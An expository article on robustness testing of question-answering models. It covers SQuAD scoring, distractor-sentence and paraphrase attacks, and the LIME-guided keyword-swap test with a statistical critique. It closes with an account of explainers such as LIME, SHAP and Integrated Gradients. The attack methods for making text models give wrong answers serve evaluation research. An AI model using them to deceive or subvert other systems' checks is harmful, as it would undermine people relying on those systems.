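# Testing the robustness of NLP models with explanation methods

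## Why test accuracy did not show whether a text model was robust

In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, a model is robust if its answer changes when an edit to its input changes the right answer, and stays the same otherwise. Researchers test for robustness by editing texts and comparing a model's answers before and after. Some choose which words to edit with an explainer, a method such as LIME or Integrated Gradients that scores how much each input word contributed to a single prediction. Interest in robustness tests grew in 2017 and 2018, when question-answering models were nearing human scores on a widely used benchmark but gave wrong answers after minor edits.

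That benchmark was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the task with a short encyclopedia passage in which precipitation "falls under gravity". One question reads "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the right answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the phrase and recognise that "under" indicates a cause here, not a place. Every answer in SQuAD is a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of the passage. Crowdworkers wrote 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles, and the researchers kept a tenth of the articles for development and another tenth for the final test.

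SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the human reference answers. F1 gives partial credit and equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference answer and R is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction. Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and a model returns "movement of the monsoon trough". Two of its four counted words are in the reference, so P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match is zero. Each question receives its highest F1 across the available references, and the dataset score is the average over questions. On the original test set, people scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, losing points mostly over inessential words like "movement of".

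*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) reports that the first model Rajpurkar and colleagues built scored 51.0% F1, and that a year later the best system scored 84.7%, while humans scored 91.2%. Jia and Liang doubted that the systems understood language nearly as well as those numbers suggested. The same crowdworkers wrote the training and test questions, following the same instructions, so a shortcut that works on most of the training data will also work on most of the test data. One such shortcut is to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question, then return a phrase of the expected type. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) points out that high accuracy indicates a good model only if the test set represents the real task. This is hard to check by hand for a large dataset.

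An ordinary test set also contains each question in only one wording, so its score does not directly show what happens when the wording changes. A model with a good score can still have either of two opposite faults. Oversensitivity means that the model changes its answer although the right answer stayed the same. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a model that correctly answered "How long is the Rhine?" with 1,230 km, but answered "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended with a second question mark. The opposite fault, overstability, means keeping the same answer when the right answer has changed. For example, a model would be overstable if it still answered "gravity" after someone changed the weather question to "What causes precipitation to form?"

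### Distractor sentences in SQuAD passages

Jia and Liang looked for failures by adding one sentence to the end of a passage. The sentence resembled an answer to the question without being one, so the right answer did not change. Their main procedure, AddSent, starts from the question, for example "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program first changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and names and numbers with similar ones, which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" The program then picks a stock false answer of the same type as the true one, here "Central Park", and uses about 50 hand-written rules to turn the new question and false answer into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers independently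 correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. AddSent tries each remaining sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, adds one of the remaining sentences at random and needs no access to the model.

In one example, Jia and Liang gave BiDAF, a reading-comprehension network published in 2016, a passage about John Elway winning Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38 and asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. The network answered correctly. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, it answered "Jeff Dean".

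They ran the test on 1,000 questions from the development set and 16 published models, 12 of which they had not used while designing the attack. Average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. The table shows some of their results, with crowdworkers' results for comparison.

| Answers from | F1, original passage | F1, one random distractor (AddOneSent) | F1, worst distractor (AddSent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
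| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Crowdworkers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The models ranked differently on the standard test than they did once distractors were added. BiDAF's ensemble (several trained copies whose predictions are combined) led the Dynamic Chunk Reader by more than ten points on unaltered passages but trailed it by more than three under AddSent. ReasoNet had the best standard score of all 16 models, but both versions of Mnemonic Reader easily beat it when distractors were present. Standard accuracy was still some guide to robustness, since logistic regression came last both with and without distractors.

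A test of this kind is fair only if people can still find the answer. Crowdworkers lost 13.1 points under AddSent, partly because it keeps the worst result over up to five versions of a question. With five groups of people answering, one group will often make a mistake for unrelated reasons. With a single random distractor, crowdworkers lost 3.4 points. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found only one added sentence that could pass for a real answer to the question.

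Jia and Liang called the failure overstability, after its underlying cause. Judged by outcome alone, it was oversensitivity as defined above, because the model's answer changed when the correct answer did not. But the program had changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", which should have stopped the added sentence from matching the question, and the model still treated it as a match. Their error analysis supports this explanation. In 96.6% of the failures the wrong answer came from the added sentence, and models kept the right answer more often when a run of words from the question appeared verbatim in the original passage. The same failure can therefore count as oversensitivity when one compares whole inputs, or as overstability when one looks at the edits that had no effect on the model.

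Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on data that included automatically generated distractors, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the distractor to the beginning of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%, against 34.3% for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage and the specific false answers used in training. All these figures come from networks of 2016 and 2017, so we can infer little from them about later systems, but success against one known attack is still weak evidence of robustness in general.

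### Why image models had a common test

Computer vision researchers had already met the same kind of failure. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes people can hardly perceive could make a network misclassify pictures. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes them as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

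For images the idea translates directly into mathematics. A picture is a list of pixel values x, and the attacker looks for a second list x′ as close to x as possible that receives a different label from the model f:

minimise ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′ and l ≠ l′

‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the original picture and the altered one. One popular choice, the L∞ distance, is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8 allows every value to move by up to 8 steps. If the limit is low enough, an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so nobody has to check the label of each altered picture.

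A shared limit on the size of changes let researchers test attacks and defences under the same conditions. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the paper on the winning attack, describes a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set the permitted change between 4 and 16, and ran every attack against every defence. A contest the following year used the same range, according to *CAAD 2018* (2018). Researchers also had common code for the attacks. Without a standard implementation, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), a good result may come from a robust model or merely from a badly written attack.

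Image researchers had not fully settled how to measure robustness. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three widely used distance measures and acknowledges that none matches human perception perfectly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), by the organisers of the NIPS contest, calls the evaluation of attacks and defences "not straightforward". But image researchers shared a simple convention that an adversarial example must be very close to the original input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses it, defining an adversarial example by a very small ‖x − x′‖, the distance between the two inputs.

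### Why the image test did not carry over to text

Text is a sequence of discrete symbols, with no intermediate values between words such as "rain" and "snow". *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, notes that this makes it unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences. It also prevents an attacker from minimising that distance with the calculus used on pixels, which requires continuous quantities. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because inserting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a thorough rewording may change every word and preserve it. Jia and Liang considered testing with paraphrases but decided against it, reasoning that most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

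Word embeddings seem to solve this problem, because they let one compute a distance between words and look up the nearest replacement for any word. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. Words with similar neighbours receive similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

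Words can be close together in this space without meaning the same thing. "Hot" and "cold", for example, end up near each other because people use them in the same contexts, as in "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" (*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*, 2026). *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) listed the nearest neighbours of some common words in GloVe, a popular set of embeddings. The closest word to "east" was "west", and the five closest to "expensive" included "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". A rule that permits any replacement within a small embedding distance would therefore allow edits that reverse the correct answer. Mrkšić and colleagues improved the vectors considerably by pushing antonyms apart and pulling synonyms together. This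 required outside knowledge about meaning, in the form of more than 12,000 antonym pairs and 31,000 synonym pairs from existing dictionaries and paraphrase collections.

So a person or a trustworthy program has to judge whether each edit changed the right answer, and that depends on the task. Replacing "movie" with "film" does not change whether a review is favourable. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" also keeps the meaning, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that it changes the right label if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English. Jia and Liang's method has the same limitation, since adding a sentence to the end of an encyclopedia passage does not change the answer, but adding one to a film review may change the verdict.

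### Which procedures existed in 2018

*Are you tough enough?* (Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek, 2018) opens with the claim that "Deep Learning NLP domain lacks procedures for the analysis of model robustness." Taken literally, this was too strong, since the paper itself cites two earlier procedures. Jia and Liang had published a complete one, with code, the year before, and Ribeiro and colleagues had published another, aimed at oversensitivity.

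Ribeiro and colleagues generated paraphrases by machine-translating English sentences into Portuguese and French and back. They scored each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x by the ratio of two probabilities from the translation system, P(x′|x) / P(x|x), capped at 1. Dividing by P(x|x) makes scores comparable between sentences with many good paraphrases and sentences with few. They used crowdworkers' judgements to set the score above which a paraphrase counted as equivalent. Whenever an equivalent paraphrase changed the model's answer, their program tried to turn the difference into a general replacement rule, such as "What is" to "What's". The program dropped rules that changed the meaning too often and selected a varied set that caused many errors. A person then decided whether to accept each rule.

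On BiDAF, the contraction to "What's" turned 2% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, and doubling the question mark did so for 3%. Each rule had a small effect, but the effects add up. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or NLP to write meaning-preserving rules for two other models. The experts' rules overturned 3.0% of correct answers to questions about images and 3.3% of correct classifications of film reviews. The program's rules overturned 14.2% and 10.9%, after the same experts removed those they considered invalid.

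These numbers cannot be compared with Jia and Liang's to tell whether BiDAF was more fragile to distractors or to rephrasing. Jia and Liang's 39-point fall in F1 is an average over all questions, including those the model had already answered badly, and it reflects the most damaging of several distractor sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues measured how many initially correct answers became wrong under one rephrasing rule or a set of them. The two groups also altered different parts of the input and checked in different ways that the correct answer had not changed.

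Challenge sets, which test a system on chosen phenomena such as negation or agreement, did not fill the gap either. Linguists had long built them, but *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* reports that most recent ones dealt with translation or with inference between sentences, and that question answering had received much less attention. The survey also calls the evaluation of attacks on text "fairly tricky".

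The 2018 claim therefore holds up well if it is narrowed to say that methods existed, but researchers had not agreed on a measure, test set or way of reporting to connect them. This also seems closer to what Rychalska and colleagues meant, since they end by calling for "specific, established procedures" that researchers would run separately from accuracy tests. Two years later, Morris and colleagues found a similar lack of common standards. TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers, had a higher published success rate than its predecessor, GeneticAttack, but GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often when Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both. As published, TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75.

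An explainer looked useful for showing which words to change when testing a model, although it could not settle what counts as a fair edit. Mudrakarta and colleagues found that a model asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" relied mainly on words such as "how" and "bricks". When they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", the model still answered "very".

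## The 2018 framework: swap the word the model relies on most

Rychalska and colleagues turned this use of an explainer into a test that others could repeat on any question-answering model. They ran LIME on a question and replaced the word with the highest importance score, which they called the keyword. A robust model would keep its answer if the new word had the same meaning. They also tried replacements that were close to the keyword in an embedding space but did not necessarily share its meaning, to test whether models relied on the meaning of words or on the numbers that represent them.

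### How they altered the questions

Their worked example is the question "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?" LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour on variations of the question and uses the formula's coefficients as importance scores. The keyword here was "people", which the researchers replaced in three ways.

| Replacement for the keyword | Resulting question |
|---|---|
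| None (original) | How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939? |
| Synonym | How many citizens lived in Warsaw in 1939? |
| Nearest neighbour in GloVe | How many those lived in Warsaw in 1939? |
| Random word | How many random lived in Warsaw in 1939? |

The synonyms came from WordNet and ELMo, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Human annotators then checked and corrected the questions. Even after this check, a synonym can be inexact. For example, someone living in Warsaw in 1939 was not necessarily a citizen, although a passage about the city's population would probably give the same number for both questions.

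The neighbour was the word whose GloVe vector had the highest cosine similarity to the keyword's. Rychalska and colleagues chose GloVe because all three models they tested took GloVe vectors as input. Like Mrkšić and colleagues, they found that words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors. "Up" and "down" are nearest neighbours with a similarity of 0.85, and "victory" is close to "defeat". "Cat" is close to "dog" because both belong to the same category. The annotators did not correct this set, so it includes harmless replacements, some that reverse a question's meaning, and others that break its grammar, as "those" does here.

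The random word served as a baseline, but it is unclear how random it was. The paper refers to random words in the plural, but its one example contains the word "random" itself, and Rychalska and colleagues write on the website of Tooploox, Basaj's employer, that they tested questions with the word "random". If every question in the set received that word, the result shows the effect of inserting one odd word.

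Rychalska and colleagues then argued that a sound model must tolerate synonyms better than embedding neighbours. They called the first kind of tolerance semantic input stability and the second numerical input stability. A model that follows meaning should keep its answer when "citizens" replaces "people" and change it when "defeat" replaces "victory". The opposite could happen because a network computes its answer from vectors, and a neighbour has nearly the same vector as the keyword, whereas a synonym's vector may be further away. If a model does tolerate neighbours better, anyone with a public set of embeddings can look up words that change a question's meaning without changing the model's answer.

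### Results for three models

Rychalska and colleagues tested BiDAF, DrQA and QANet on 1,500 altered SQuAD questions, 500 for each kind of replacement. DrQA was a popular system from 2017 whose simple design formed the core of many others. QANet, from 2018, processes text with convolution (a way of combining neighbouring words) and self-attention (a way of relating words at any distance).

They counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the swap, because it is unclear what a change in a wrong answer would mean. A model that no replacement affected would therefore score 1.00, and the distance from 1.00 is the failure rate. DrQA scored 0.69 after neighbour swaps, so it lost 31% of the answers it had previously got right. This loss is easy to miss because the models' scores after neighbour swaps happen to be close to their ordinary exact-match scores, and for DrQA both are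 0.69.

| Model | Exact match, original questions | F1, original questions | Accuracy, synonym | Accuracy, neighbour | Accuracy, random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| BiDAF | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| QANet | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

With synonyms, the models failed on 30% to 36% of questions. These failures are the study's clearest sign of oversensitivity, since annotators had checked that the right answer stayed the same. The rate is far above the 2% for Ribeiro and colleagues' "What's" rule on BiDAF, but that rule did not change the important words.

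The three models also failed the criterion, since each kept more answers after neighbour swaps than after synonym swaps. Rychalska and colleagues called this "an unwelcome result" and concluded that the models were overstable to small changes in embedding space. However, the differences are only five points for DrQA and BiDAF and two for QANet, and the paper does not estimate how much of that could be due to chance.

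One can make a rough estimate from the table. If each accuracy p comes from n independent questions, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies, meaning its typical variation by chance, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For DrQA, with 500 questions per set, the standard error of the gap is √(0.69 × 0.31/500 + 0.64 × 0.36/500), or about 0.030, so the gap of 0.05 is 1.7 standard errors. The same calculation, which is not in the paper, gives 1.7 standard errors for BiDAF and 0.7 for QANet. Researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as more than noise. Dropping the questions that a model first answered wrongly would weaken the evidence further. If DrQA lost 31% of its questions, in line with its exact-match score, about 345 would remain in each set, and its gap would shrink to 1.4 standard errors.

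The results point in the same direction for all three models, which adds only a little evidence. If the models answered the same questions, an unusually hard batch of synonyms would have lowered all three scores.

Rychalska and colleagues also did not change the same words in both sets, so the sets differ in the words replaced as well as the type of replacement. Every word in GloVe has a nearest neighbour, but many words have no synonym in WordNet, which covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, not question words like "who". The synonym set may therefore contain a larger share of nouns and verbs, and models may be more sensitive to changes in those. Separating the two effects would require replacing the same keyword in the same question once with a synonym and once with a neighbour, then comparing each pair of answers.

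It is also unclear which model's keywords the test replaced. Rychalska and colleagues write that 500 questions came from "each of the 3 algorithms", which seems to mean the three kinds of replacement. But they also say that the algorithms "attend to different words in the question (as measured by LIME)", and they recommend merging the sets to test any new model. Both remarks would make more sense if "algorithms" meant the three question-answering models and each had its own 500 questions. The difference matters because LIME explains one model at a time. If all three models answered the same questions, a word that was the keyword for DrQA may have had much less effect on QANet's answers.

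Two comparisons in the table are better supported. Random words did far more damage than synonyms or neighbours, with gaps of between 5.5 and 8.6 standard errors if each set had 500 questions. DrQA and QANet had the same exact match on ordinary questions, but the share of answers QANet kept after synonym swaps was six percentage points higher, a gap of about two standard errors. This is some evidence that equally accurate models can differ in robustness.

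### Why a high neighbour score is hard to interpret

Even if the gaps were large enough to rule out chance, it would be unclear what score a good model should get on the neighbour questions, because some of them have a different right answer from the original. Rychalska and colleagues judged that 37% of the neighbour swaps introduced an antonym or another severe change of meaning. If all of those swaps changed the right answer, a perfectly robust model would keep its answer on the remaining 63% and score 0.63. The three models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, so by that standard they kept somewhat too many answers overall.

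A score of exactly 0.63 would not prove that a model was robust either, since it could have kept the wrong 63%. What matters is whether a model distinguishes harmful swaps from harmless ones. Rychalska and colleagues reported half of the information needed to check this. On the harmful swaps, DrQA changed its answer 37% of the time (by coincidence the same number as the share of swaps that were harmful) and therefore kept it 63% of the time. Since DrQA kept 69% of its answers over the whole set, it must have kept about 73% on the harmless swaps:

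(0.69 − 0.37 × 0.63) / 0.63 ≈ 0.73

This calculation is not in the paper either, and it assumes that harmful swaps made up 37% of the questions on which DrQA was scored. If so, DrQA was only ten percentage points more likely to keep its answer when the swap preserved the question's meaning than when it did not. This is better evidence of overstability than the comparison between neighbours and synonyms, because both groups use the same kind of replacement.

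DrQA changed its answer on only 37% of harmful swaps, and even that figure may overstate how well it did, because Rychalska and colleagues counted any change, whether or not the new answer was right. In many cases there may have been no right answer. The study used the original 2016 version of SQuAD, which contained only questions that the passage answers, and a model trained on it always returned some span. If a swap produced a question that the passage did not address, the best response would have been to decline. In their account for Tooploox, Rychalska and colleagues say that an ideal model would be able to return "no answer".

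### Retraining DrQA

Rychalska and colleagues next tried to make DrQA, which had the lowest synonym score, more robust. They reasoned that the swaps succeeded because the model depended too heavily on single words. Their first method, REM, added two or three copies of every question to the training data, each with one randomly chosen word missing and the same answer. They took the idea from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely on any one of them.

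The second method, GRAD, let training adjust the word embeddings. Developers often leave embeddings fixed if adjusting them does not improve accuracy. Rychalska and colleagues thought that a model might still learn something about synonyms from the adjustment, and they allowed it for the top 10,000 words in one version and the top 30,000 in another.

Both methods raised accuracy on synonyms by at most seven points, but they also raised accuracy on neighbours. Neither noticeably affected exact match or F1 on the original questions. The table compares the original DrQA with the version that had three shortened copies of each question. The last row repeats the calculation above for both versions.

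| Measure | Original DrQA | Retrained with three shortened copies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers kept after synonym swaps | 64% | 70% |
| Answers kept after all neighbour swaps | 69% | 77% |
| Answers changed after harmful neighbour swaps | 37% | 30% |
| Answers kept after harmless neighbour swaps (calculated) | 73% | 81% |

The retrained model is more robust to synonyms and has caught up with QANet on them, but it is worse by the researchers' own criterion because the gap between neighbours and synonyms grew from five points to seven. It also changed its answer less often when a swap altered the question's meaning. This rate fell from 37% to 34% with two shortened copies and to 30% with three. Rychalska and colleagues acknowledged this problem and wrote that the higher synonym score did not mean the model understood semantics.

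This side effect is unsurprising given the training data. Without the word "people", the question about Warsaw still has the same answer, and a model should learn to give it. Without "1939", the question no longer has a single answer if the passage gives the population for several years, but the model is still trained to give the original number. A model trained on many such examples can learn to keep its answer when any single word changes. It will then give the same answer when "citizens" replaces "people", but also when "1945" replaces "1939", which changes the meaning of the question.

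A model that ignored the keyword completely would score 1.00 on synonyms, neighbours and random words alike. The synonym test cannot detect this because it contains only edits that preserve meaning, which a model can pass either by processing the new word correctly or by ignoring it. A fair test should also include edits that change the meaning and report those results separately.

One can combine the two by counting how often DrQA responded correctly to neighbour questions, either by keeping its answer after a harmless swap or by changing it after a harmful one. The original model did so on about 59% of them and the retrained model on about 62%. This is a small net gain, but a model that never changed its answer would have scored 63%. All three figures depend on the assumption that every harmful swap changed the right answer.

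Adjusting the embeddings did not have the same drawback. Harmful swaps changed the answer 38% of the time with 10,000 adjustable words and 36% with 30,000, compared with 37% for the original model. Rychalska and colleagues wrote that these models were less overstable than the original, but only the 10,000-word model was, and by one percentage point. The set had about 185 harmful swaps, so one point is fewer than two questions. Even the fall from 37% to 30% under word removal is only about 13 questions.

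Rychalska (2023) presents her doctoral work in *A Multimodal and Interpretable Recommender System for Massive Datasets*. She lists the hypothesis that training a model against some adversarial examples strengthens it against related ones. She also names a 2019 study in which the group turned to corrupted text.

### The missing control

Rychalska and colleagues concluded, correctly, that the models did worse after changes to the words LIME had identified as important. But the models might have done just as badly after changes to other words, so the result doesn't show whether the words' importance mattered.

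To find out whether LIME's choice of word matters, one would replace a randomly chosen word with a synonym and compare the failure rates. In the Warsaw question, this might mean changing "lived" to "resided" and leaving "people" alone. DrQA failed on 36% of questions when the keyword was replaced with a synonym. If it also failed on about 36% when a randomly chosen word was replaced with a synonym, LIME would have added nothing. If it failed on only 10%, LIME would have helped testers find the model's weak points. The study does not make this comparison. Its random set does not provide one either, because it still replaced the keyword, only with a random word instead of a synonym.

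A control that swaps randomly chosen words should draw only on words that have synonyms, since words such as "in" have none, and preferably on the same parts of speech as the keywords. Otherwise the comparison would partly measure the difference between nouns and other words, and a tester could exploit that difference without any explainer. Later researchers did run tests with randomly chosen words.

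Rychalska and colleagues mention another advantage of LIME, that it works without access to the model's internal calculations. It can therefore be used more widely than methods that need the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to tiny changes in its input. But choosing a word at random doesn't need this access either, and it takes much less computation, since LIME has to query the model many times for each question.

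### Two companion studies

The same group published two short papers about DrQA in 2018 that are relevant to the missing control. In the first, *How much should you ask?*, Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) used LIME to see how much of a question the model needed. LIME was made to explain classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, but DrQA picks a span from a passage, so they treated every word in the passage as a possible label. They then varied the question while keeping the passage constant, and took the scores for the first word of the correct answer.

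They took 800 questions that DrQA had answered correctly and deleted one word at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring word and asking the shortened question again after each deletion. They defined the root question as the shortest version that DrQA still answered correctly. The root question for "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" was the single word "type", which was also the keyword, and DrQA answered it with "sedimentary".

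Of the root questions, 32% had only one word, and 10% had seven or more. About half included a question word such as "who" or "what". In some cases Basaj and colleagues could delete more than 90% of a question. They partly blamed the data, because SQuAD passages are short and cover one subject. A passage about the rocks of the Grand Canyon will probably mention only one "type", so a model can find the answer by locating that word.

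This may also help explain the swap test's results. If DrQA often finds its answer by matching the keyword to the passage, a synonym that does not appear there could break the match. The finding also suggests that low-scoring words matter less to the model than high-scoring ones, as they should if LIME works. But Basaj and colleagues did not delete words in random order for comparison, so their experiment has the same gap as the swap test. They were also generous in counting an answer as right if it shared at least one word with the reference. For example, when the reference was "impediments and difficulties", they accepted a 12-word span that began with that phrase.

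They described their finding as overstability, but the term fits less well than it seems because the single word "type" has no definite right answer for DrQA to miss. A person asked to respond to it with a phrase from the passage might well choose "sedimentary" too. The experiment shows how little of a question DrQA used, but it cannot show how often DrQA's answers were wrong for the questions it received.

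The second companion study, *Does it care what you asked?* (Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues, 2018), did reverse the meaning of questions, though without an explainer. It replaced verbs with antonyms from WordNet, or with a random verb when WordNet had no antonym, and negated auxiliary verbs, turning "does" into "doesn't". For example, "participate" became "drop out" in "How many teams participate in the Notre Dame Bookstore Basketball tournament?" DrQA gave the same answer as before in 90.5% of cases on the SQuAD development set, and its average confidence fell only from 0.61 to 0.60.

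They looked for the cause in DrQA's question attention, the learned weights it gives the words of a question. They concluded that the model had learned to devalue verbs, since nouns had an average absolute score of 5.43 and verbs only 2.32. Their more detailed figures weaken this conclusion. Auxiliary verbs averaged 0.63, but all other verbs averaged 4.16, well above the 2.39 for words that were neither nouns nor verbs. DrQA gave main verbs considerable weight and still rarely changed its answer when those verbs changed, so a high attention score did not mean that the answer depended on the word.

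Their explanation based on the data is more convincing. In SQuAD, a given name or noun usually appears in just one sentence of a passage. A model that finds the sentence mentioning the basketball tournament can return the number of teams without checking what the teams did. Rychalska and colleagues suggested adding passages in which the same nouns recur with different verbs, so that a model would have to distinguish between the verbs.

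The verb experiment is the closest thing to a control for the swap test in the group's 2018 work. DrQA changed its answer on 9.5% of questions when a verb was replaced with its opposite or a random verb, but on 36% when the keyword was replaced with a synonym. The choice of word therefore seems to matter a great deal, perhaps more than whether the replacement preserves the meaning. The comparison is only suggestive, because the verb experiment included questions that DrQA had answered wrongly as well as those it had answered correctly, and it counted slightly different spans, such as "18th" and "18th overall", as the same answer. Verbs are also not a random sample of words, and a tester who replaced nouns without running LIME might have found as many failures.

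## Finding the words the model relies on

Rychalska and colleagues found their keywords with LIME, but a tester could use any explainer, and different explainers can pick different words from the same question. The tester also has to decide which of the model's outputs to explain and how to score a word that the model splits into pieces.

### Choosing what to explain

The tester first picks one number for the explainer to explain. For a classifier, this is normally the probability of the class it predicted. A question-answering model such as BiDAF gives every word in the passage one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. Basaj and colleagues explained only the start probability, but the tester can multiply the two to cover the whole answer. Either way, the explainer must keep using the probability of the original answer, even when an altered question leads the model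 to prefer another, because the scores measure how that probability changes.

The tester can also explain the correct answer instead of the predicted one. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this for film reviews and found words with negative scores, which means the network did better without them. One was "bonehead" in the strongly positive review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Such words help to explain a model's mistakes. The choice of answer makes no difference in the swap test, because that test uses only questions the model first answered correctly.

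### Scoring words by deleting them

Occlusion is the simplest explainer. It removes one word, runs the model again and records how far the output f falls:

score(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

A question with n words takes n + 1 runs, including one for the original. Li and colleagues used a variant that measures the relative change in the log probability.

LIME deletes several words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it two years before their work on paraphrase rules. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard program does with a text:

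1. It picks at random how many of the text's distinct words to delete, from one to all of them.
2. It picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of each.
3. It runs the model on what remains and records the output y.
4. It repeats this 5,000 times by default, and gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts y from which words are present.

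The fit chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)²

where zᵢⱼ is 1 if word j is present in version i and 0 if it is absent. The coefficient βⱼ is the importance score of word j. The weight πᵢ depends only on t, the share of distinct words deleted:

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν² ), with ν = 0.25 by default

"How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?" has seven distinct words, since "in" occurs twice. A version with one of them removed has a weight of 0.96, with four removed 0.39, and with six removed 0.05.

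Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives sensible scores for simple models, such as linear ones. But they found no principled way to choose ν, and in one of their examples the score of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as ν increased. LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words like "Posting". This word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

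Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine starting with an empty question and adding its words one at a time, noting how much the output changes as each word arrives. The change can depend on which words are already there, so SHAP takes the average over all possible orders. For word i in a question with the set of words F, this works out as

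φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

S is any set of words that could be added before i, and the factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly those words are added before i. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the full question and the output for the empty one, which LIME does not guarantee.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n words. That is over a billion runs for 30 words, so Lundberg and Lee proposed an estimate called Kernel SHAP. It fits a linear formula as LIME does, but also gives high weight to versions with almost all the words missing. The exact calculation is practical for short questions. The Warsaw question has only 128 versions if the two occurrences of "in" count as one word, far fewer than the 5,000 samples that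 LIME draws by default.

### Integrated Gradients

A tester with access to the model's internal calculations can compute the gradient of its output with respect to each word's vector. The gradient at the actual input can mislead, because the output may already have levelled off. If a review contains so much praise that the model's positive score is near its maximum, slightly changing any one word's vector barely changes the score, so every gradient is close to zero, even for the words of praise.

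Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from an empty input x′, in which every word vector consists of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, xᵢ is one number in a word's vector, and α runs from 0 at the empty input x′ to 1 at the real input x. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, although a translation model needed up to 1,000. The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so a tester can check whether the program used enough points.

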